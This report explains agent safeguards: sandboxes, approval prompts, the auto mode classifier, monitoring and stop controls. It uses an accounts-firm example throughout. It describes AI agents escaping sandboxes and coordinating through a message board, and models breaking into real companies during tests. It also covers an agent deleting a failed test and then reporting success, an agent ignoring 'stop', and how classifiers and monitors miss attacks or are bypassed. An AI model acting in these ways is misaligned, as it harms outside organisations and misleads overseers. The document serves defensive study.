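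METR's findings are valuable because OpenAI didn't write them, but they mainly cover the week of 7 to 13 July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. OpenAI's account is the main source for what happened earlier.

According to that account, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and breaking a ban on internet access in late May. The people who handled an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know how significant this was. They closed a known route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

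The hundreds of sandboxes all depended on the same service, so they were less separate than they looked. When one agent found a way through, it could tell the others. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against such designs in 1975, with the rule that programs should share as little as possible.

There were also few safeguards beyond the barrier itself. OpenAI had left out the ones it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. OpenAI is now building its networks so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. California has since sued the company over the attack.

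### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

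In all four, a model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the connection open. Neither company had checked, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
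- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into a company's systems, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. This is the company's own assessment, although it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

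In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else stopped the models, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic has since added software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asks its partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false.

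Both companies were testing models' ability to break into computers, with safeguards reduced. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and an accounts assistant doesn't need to look for flaws in the bank's software to do its job. But any firm's sandbox could have an open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests, and firms can easily check for one.

Before each Boundary-Bench run, Davidovich and colleagues' software tries several actions that the sandbox should block, such as reaching a forbidden address or getting around the proxy. If any succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The accounts firm could do the same each morning with a short script that tries to open a forbidden website and change a protected file. Such a check would have caught Anthropic's open connection, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's shared service.

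## Who should approve risky actions, a person or another model?

A sandbox can't distinguish the accounts assistant's good payments from its bad ones, but the harness can hold each payment and show an approval prompt. This is a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs.

The accounts assistant might make a dozen payments a week, and the bookkeeper can compare each one with its order. A coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, mostly for harmless actions. After a while people click "allow" without reading the request, a habit known as approval fatigue.

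*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

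A second model can answer the approval prompts instead of a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. No dangerous command ran, even when a tester approved one.

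People refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two decisions differed, and the other entries in this table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using them as a second check behind the classifier would have added very little protection.

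The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early on the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. People might take more care with their own company's database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

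The test also covered only clearly dangerous commands, whereas many real accidents involve commands that would be fine in another folder or with another person's permission. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, as it published the study in its announcement of the new default, alongside its claim that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that auto mode would probably also do better in a more realistic test, though perhaps by less.

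### What users do at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans.

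Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command that begins with "python".

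Without a classifier, many users would have no review at all. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules while it is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

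This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches to manual review when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions would involve riskier work, and more of them would end in serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

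#### How experienced users supervise

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February when manual approval was still the default, found two trends among Claude Code users:

- People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.
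- New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work before the agent stops. Experienced users did so in about 9%.

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that they intervene in time to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

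Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The 1,053-tester study supports that argument. But watching an agent and interrupting it suits programming, where people can test the result and usually undo it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt, and a bookkeeper watching the accounts assistant would have no more time to stop a payment.

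### How an action classifier works

An action classifier is a model that judges each proposed action and blocks those it finds dangerous or unauthorised. In auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness lets some calls run without review. Reading and searching files are exempt because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder are exempt because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, also still apply.
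2. Every other call goes to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the call, the model reads the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
4. If the answer is still "block", the agent receives the refusal and the reason, and looks for a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the session.

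The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's other text and the tool results.

#### The price of each choice

Exempting file edits from the classifier's checks makes routine programming faster and cheaper, but an edit can sometimes do as much damage as a command.

The fast filter blocks too many harmless calls to be used alone, so the model reasons about flagged calls in a second stage. In Anthropic's tests, the filter by itself blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut the blocked harmless calls to 0.4% but raised the missed dangerous ones to 17%. Reasoning only about flagged calls takes much less compute than reasoning about all of them.

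Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from misleading it, for example by stating that the user has already approved a deletion. Withholding tool results keeps instructions planted in web pages and files from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

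The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the accounts assistant calls `pay` with a new account number for Harlow Paper, the call looks the same whether the number came from the supplier file or from a stranger's email. Anthropic has since added a few more facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

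OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. Its *Auto-review* describes a reviewing agent that sees tool results and the main agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything. It could find out where the account number came from, but planted text can reach it too.

If the agent can continue after a refusal, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, but a hijacked agent gets more attempts before the harness stops it. Both companies tell the agent not to try to get around the block. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

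### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The false negative rate was 17%, or about nine misses, on 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

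Fifty-two is a small sample. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate of 0.17, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The classifier may therefore miss anywhere from about 9% to 30% of dangerous actions.

This range accounts only for chance. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its collection of real overeager actions to tune the fast filter, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

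In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The accounts assistant could cause a similar problem. If the bookkeeper says "settle up with Harlow", that probably doesn't cover paying next month's order in advance.

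Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. With Anthropic's rates, the results would be roughly these:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous calls blocked, of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Dangerous calls missed, of 10 | 1 | 2 |

Even with both stages, about five in six blocks are false alarms, because harmless calls far outnumber dangerous ones. A person who had to review every block would mostly see mistakes and might soon start overruling the blocks. In auto mode, the agent responds to most blocks by trying something else.

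Missing two actions in ten is much better than having no review, but it could still be expensive if each were a £2,000 payment. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who does read every prompt, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI reports similar figures for Auto-review, although it used different test cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests.

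### Outside tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

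These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) focuses on the problems that remain, including when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop some work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop it. Apollo knows this problem well because it builds its own monitor.

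Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
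| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack with no permission checks at all, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review, together with the Codex sandbox, cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The test is good evidence that these Claude models are harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, but auto mode's much better results are weak evidence that it is a better reviewer than Auto-review.

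There are other reasons to treat the results with caution. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models it tested. It also used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/720, or 0.4%, if the attempts were independent. But ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent, and counting each scenario once raises the upper limit to about 3/72, or 4%.

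Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the result. Attackers who adapt have defeated many model-based filters. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report of bypassing auto mode less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test in April 2026 produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but often left the limits of the task vague. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names.

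The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, a false negative rate of 81.0%.

File edits accounted for 51 of the misses. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files instead, which had the same effect in the simulation. The classifier didn't review these edits because edits inside the project folder are exempt. It reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions but missed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviewed.

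Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which made the test harder than ordinary work. They also tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Still, the test exposes a weakness that matters to the accounts firm. Suppose the bookkeeper writes "pay the Dunmore bill" and the supplier file contains both Dunmore Print and Dunmore Packaging. The classifier isn't given the file, so it can't determine which company sent an invoice. A fixed rule that compares each payment with an open order would catch a payment to the wrong supplier.

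### Running the command first

Sometimes the danger isn't visible in the call. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, and could include the program's source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records what happens. A reviewing model then gets a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password file. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

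The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a routine command hid destructive code. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Both reviewers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the second row doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But using the same model for both makes it easier to see how much the extra information helped. Caper's advantage was smaller on another benchmark, SABER, where the harm was less well hidden. On that benchmark, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%.

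A stricter reviewer would not have solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's reviewing model the whole conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. The extra step added only about half a second to each approved command.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so the accounts assistant couldn't use it to try out a payment at the bank. Hidden code might also detect the test run and wait to do its damage. The firm can still use the same idea by having ordinary software work out what a payment would do before anyone approves it. For example, it could report which account would receive the money and how much the firm has already paid that supplier this month.

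### Which decisions to leave to people

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users do read plans. But the agent writes its plan before it has seen everything. "Check the inbox and pay this week's invoices" is a sensible plan, yet an agent following it could still pay a stranger. Plan approval is much more useful if the harness then enforces the plan, as CaMeL does by turning it into a program.

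Another option is to ask only when the agent needs more permission than it already has, as Progent does when a policy expands. Auto-review similarly reviews only requests to go beyond the Codex sandbox or its other permissions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

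If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This is good advice, but those limits then determine which actions get reviewed. Paying a false invoice from a listed supplier, for example, wouldn't require any new permission, so the payment wouldn't reach the reviewer.

People can also concentrate on actions that they can't undo. Anthropic had Claude assess a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its business customers and other developers, and Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This estimate is rough because Claude saw each call without the full system around it.

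Some users already work this way. At Garner Health, an American healthcare company, an engineering manager set up auto mode so that it can't approve messages to other people. Claude Code makes such exceptions easy because, according to Anthropic, the classifier runs only after any rules that require a person's approval. The accounts firm could let a classifier review most of the assistant's work and still require the bookkeeper's approval for every payment.

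A bookkeeper can review a dozen payments a week, preferably as one list on a Thursday afternoon. To help the bookkeeper spot problems, the list should show the order, the account number, whether that number has changed, and the total paid to the supplier so far. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products instead show the raw command on a single line.

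Approval also can't replace a limit on total spending. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that splits a payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack succeeded every time without a total limit and never with one.

The bookkeeper may not be careful even if prompts are rare. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. The bookkeeper may do much better because they know the suppliers and will have to explain any loss, but nobody has tested this.

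The firm could test whether its bookkeeper catches bad payments. Once a month, the harness could add a false payment to the list, with the wrong account number or no matching order, and block it from reaching the bank. If the bookkeeper keeps approving these payments, the firm should rely less on the bookkeeper's approval and more on the supplier list and spending limits.

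## What can monitoring detect, and can it stop harm in time?

Some harm doesn't show up in any single payment. Suppose the accounts firm lets its assistant pay delivery charges of up to £40 without an order, because nobody wants to raise an order for a courier. Dunmore Print, which normally bills two such charges a month, starts billing £38 three times a week. The payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so every payment passes the harness's rules, and a classifier or a busy bookkeeper would probably approve it too. After four weeks the firm has paid £456 for deliveries that may never have happened.

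To catch this, the firm has to look at the payments together. The simplest check is a running total. If aᵢ is the amount of a delivery charge from one supplier and tᵢ is the day the assistant paid it, the total for the 30 days up to day t is

T(t) = Σ aᵢ, over charges with t − 30 < tᵢ ≤ t.

Suppose the firm sets a limit of £150 per supplier. Leaving aside any earlier charges, three payments come to £114 and four to £152, so the fourth breaks the limit in the second week. If the harness totals the payments before making each one, it can hold the fourth charge, and the firm loses £114. If a program totals them every night, the firm loses £152. If the bookkeeper does it at the end of the month, the firm loses the full £456. A supplier who knew the limit could stay just under it, and detecting a fraud spread over several suppliers would require a total across all of them.

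Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes blocking interventions, such as sandboxes and classifiers, which can stop an action, from asynchronous monitoring, which reviews what agents do without delaying them. Asynchronous monitoring can review a whole session at once, but some of the harm may already have happened by then.

Reading whole sessions can also reveal problems unrelated to money. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) found that agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions. In one example, an agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Programmers delete tests all the time, so the deletion would look suspicious only to someone who compared it with the task and the final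 report.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor can be a simple program, like the one that adds up delivery charges, or another language model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that developers now commonly have a model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security monitoring. Written reasoning is the text in which the agent plans its next step. Each source leaves something out:

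| What the monitor reads | What it could show at the accounts firm | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | How often the assistant pays Dunmore £38 | Where the figure came from |
| Tool results | The invoice that asked for £38 | Whether the delivery took place |
| Written reasoning | Why the assistant thought the charge needed no order | Anything the model left out or described wrongly |
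| System events | A Python program opening the supplier file | Whether a permitted payment was sensible |

OpenAI advises companies to combine such records. The gateway that handles access requests can show what an agent attempted, the computer's own records can show the state of the software at the time, and the harness can often help explain the purpose. Investigators can link these records only if they share identifiers. They also need to know which attempts succeeded, because three entries for a £1,900 payment to Kestrel Factoring could mean three refusals or a loss of £5,700.

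Monitoring depends on accurate records. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) argues that if an agent might be an adversary, companies should protect the software that records and displays its work as carefully as their other critical security systems. Rein thinks current agents are still fairly bad at concealing what they do, and the recent break-ins left plenty of evidence, but this may change. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

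### How AgentGuardian learns what is normal

A running total catches only the pattern that somebody thought to add up. The alternative is to record how an agent normally works and flag anything different. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTGUARDIAN*, built a system that does this:

1. During a trial period, people use the agent normally while software records every run. The researchers assume that nothing bad happens in this period, though staff can remove odd entries by hand.
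2. The system draws a graph of the tools. It adds an arrow from tool A to tool B if B came directly after A in at least one normal run. It also stores the sequences of calls that may lead up to each tool.
3. For each tool, it groups similar inputs and turns each group into a rule. A rule might cover file names of a certain form. It also limits the time of day, the length of the text and the processing time.
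4. From then on, the system checks every call against both the graph and the rules.

If R₁ to R_K are the rules for one tool, a call to it may run only if

(the path to this call is in the graph) ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ R_K).

The agent must have arrived by a familiar route, and the input must fit at least one familiar group. Otherwise, the system raises an alert and reports the violation to the model, and in serious cases it can end the run.

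At the accounts firm, the usual route would be `read_email`, `get_order`, `pay`. If the assistant suddenly read the whole supplier file and then started a Python program, the graph would have no such path. But the graph would not catch Dunmore's charges. The firm has always let the assistant pay small delivery charges without looking up an order, so the arrow from `read_email` to `pay` is already there. AgentGuardian's numerical limits cover things like text length and timing, and it doesn't add up payments.

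#### Results and false alarms

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, the system learned from 60 normal runs and then screened 40 more normal requests and 10 bad ones. Across both agents, it caught 18 of the 20 bad requests and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 normal ones.

With only 20 bad cases, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 30%, based on the same Wilson interval used for auto mode. Some cases were also easy. Two of the research assistant examples used malformed email addresses, while a real thief would supply one that works.

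This method raises false alarms when the work is unfamiliar. Half of them came from requests with unusually long inputs (up to five times the expected length) or processing times (up to ten times the expected duration). In the rest, the agent took a legitimate route that had not come up in the 60 learning runs. The accounts assistant would have the same trouble with its first credit note or its first invoice in euros, because a legitimate new step and an attack both show up as arrows missing from the graph.

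The system also flagged six normal requests in which the agent made a mistake, such as inventing the names of files to summarise. Abaev and colleagues count these separately, which is fair because a monitor should catch accidental errors too.

A longer learning period would include more of the rare cases, and it makes the rules tighter. The rule for a file-writing tool accepted almost any text when it was based on 10 examples, but was much more specific when based on 60. But if an attack goes unnoticed during the learning period, the system will treat it as normal from then on.

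A person should also read the resulting rules. Abaev and colleagues describe one rule as limiting an agent to text files in two folders, but the pattern they print has a third option that matches text files in any folder.

### How quickly people respond

Even an accurate alarm may come too late. Rein links to an OpenAI report of an incident in which the company's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Even that review would have started too late at PocketOS, where the agent did its damage in nine seconds.

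The loss before an agent stops is roughly

L = r × a × (d + w + s),

where r is the number of bad payments per minute, a is the average amount, d is the time until the alarm, w is the wait for a reviewer and s is the time from the start of the review to the stop. Suppose the accounts assistant gets stuck in a loop and pays £38 every minute. With OpenAI's times, it would run for 168 minutes and pay out £6,384. An alarm after one minute instead of 15 would save only £532, because most of the loss comes after the reviewer has started. OpenAI's reviewers may have had less reason to hurry than a firm that is losing money, but a faster detector is of little use to a firm with nobody ready to act on it.

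Searches of old records can take months to uncover an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in from January that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the other transcripts, and the company could notify the affected organisations, but it was too late to prevent the January break-in.

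UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute's agents took sustained action against real people during a test, beyond what their task called for. In response, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, added monitoring that works while a test is running, and tightened controls on internet access.

### Delays, caps and reversible actions

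The accounts firm can't afford a reviewer who watches the assistant all day. It can, however, give a slow reviewer enough time.

One way to stop harm in time is to delay execution. The assistant prepares payments all week, but they wait in a queue until Friday at noon, after the nightly totals and the bookkeeper's Thursday review. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem and act on it, including over weekends. A 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening ends while the office is empty. The assistant also shouldn't be able to skip the queue for urgent payments, because a fraudulent invoice is quite likely to be marked urgent. Suppliers therefore wait longer, and the bookkeeper has to release the payments that really are urgent.

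A spending cap limits losses even if nobody notices a problem. With a cap of £500 a day, the looping assistant stops after 13 payments, at £494 instead of £6,384. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before it needs another independent decision. For a capped assistant, the largest loss from payments in one day is easy to work out in advance. But the cap has to be high enough to cover a normal Friday's payments, and it limits only spending, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending an email that gives away every supplier's bank details.

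The firm can also replace permanent actions with ones that people can undo. An email tool can archive messages instead of deleting them, or save a reply as a draft instead of sending it. Railway now does this for databases by delaying deletions for 48 hours. The delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in that time and the agent has no tool for making it permanent sooner. Some effects are hard or impossible to reverse. A bank transfer is hard to recover once the recipient has moved the money on, and a confidential file can't be made secret again after a stranger has read it.

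### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. By her account on X, she had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting her email. She messaged it from her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long conversation to make room for more text.

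Both of her safeguards were messages to the model. The model may not see a message that says "stop" until several more calls have run, and then it still has to choose to obey. A stop control should work on the software around the model, and from wherever the user happens to be. For the accounts assistant, one button on the bookkeeper's phone could do the following:

- make the harness refuse all further calls and end any programs that are running
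- suspend the assistant's credentials at the bank and the email provider
- cancel the payments still in the queue

Ending a task and revoking a credential are separate steps because, as OpenAI points out, neither implies the other. A token may stay valid after the task ends if the agent has already passed it to another service, and work already underway may continue after a credential is revoked.

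Stopping an agent can also cause problems. If the assistant is stopped after it makes a payment but before it enters the payment in the ledger, it may pay the same bill again after a restart, so the bookkeeper should compare the bank statement with the ledger before the restart. OpenAI recommends that companies write down who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and what has to happen before it resumes, then practise the procedure before they give the agent much freedom. Yue would have found out in a practice run that her phone couldn't stop the agent.

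Software can also stop an agent. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to well-defined steps that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to a person. At the accounts firm, software could suspend payments when spending exceeds the cap, since a false alarm would at worst delay a payment. The bookkeeper would then decide whether Dunmore had cheated the firm.

### What AI companies disclose about their own agents

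It is hard to know how well monitoring works in practice. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The companies that build the models run many agents themselves, so their experience should be some of the best evidence available.

OpenAI let METR test its internal monitoring in a pilot exercise. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched them, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

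Gaps in coverage reduce the value of even a good monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the bad behaviour it can see. At 75% coverage it catches about 68% of all bad behaviour, and at 94% coverage about 85%. These figures assume that monitored and unmonitored agents misbehave equally often, which may be too generous, since unmonitored agents could be doing quite different work.

Anthropic's Risk Report has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including a section on important limitations. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, it also covers a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

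METR reviewed part of that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

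A review like this can test a company's argument but is unlikely to find a gap the company doesn't know about. METR found new vulnerabilities at OpenAI by examining the monitoring system itself.

### The cost of watching

AgentGuardian wrongly rejected one normal run in ten. If the accounts assistant does 50 jobs a week, that rate would produce about five false alarms, and at ten minutes each the bookkeeper would spend 50 minutes a week checking them. If one job in a thousand is bad and the monitor catches nine out of ten of these, the bookkeeper would see a real case about every five months, after roughly 110 false alarms. By then they may well be dismissing alerts without reading them, as people do with approval prompts.

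The firm can reduce the load by sending urgent alerts only for events that could cost a lot of money, such as a broken spending cap. Everything else can go on the Thursday list, though the firm will then catch some small losses late.

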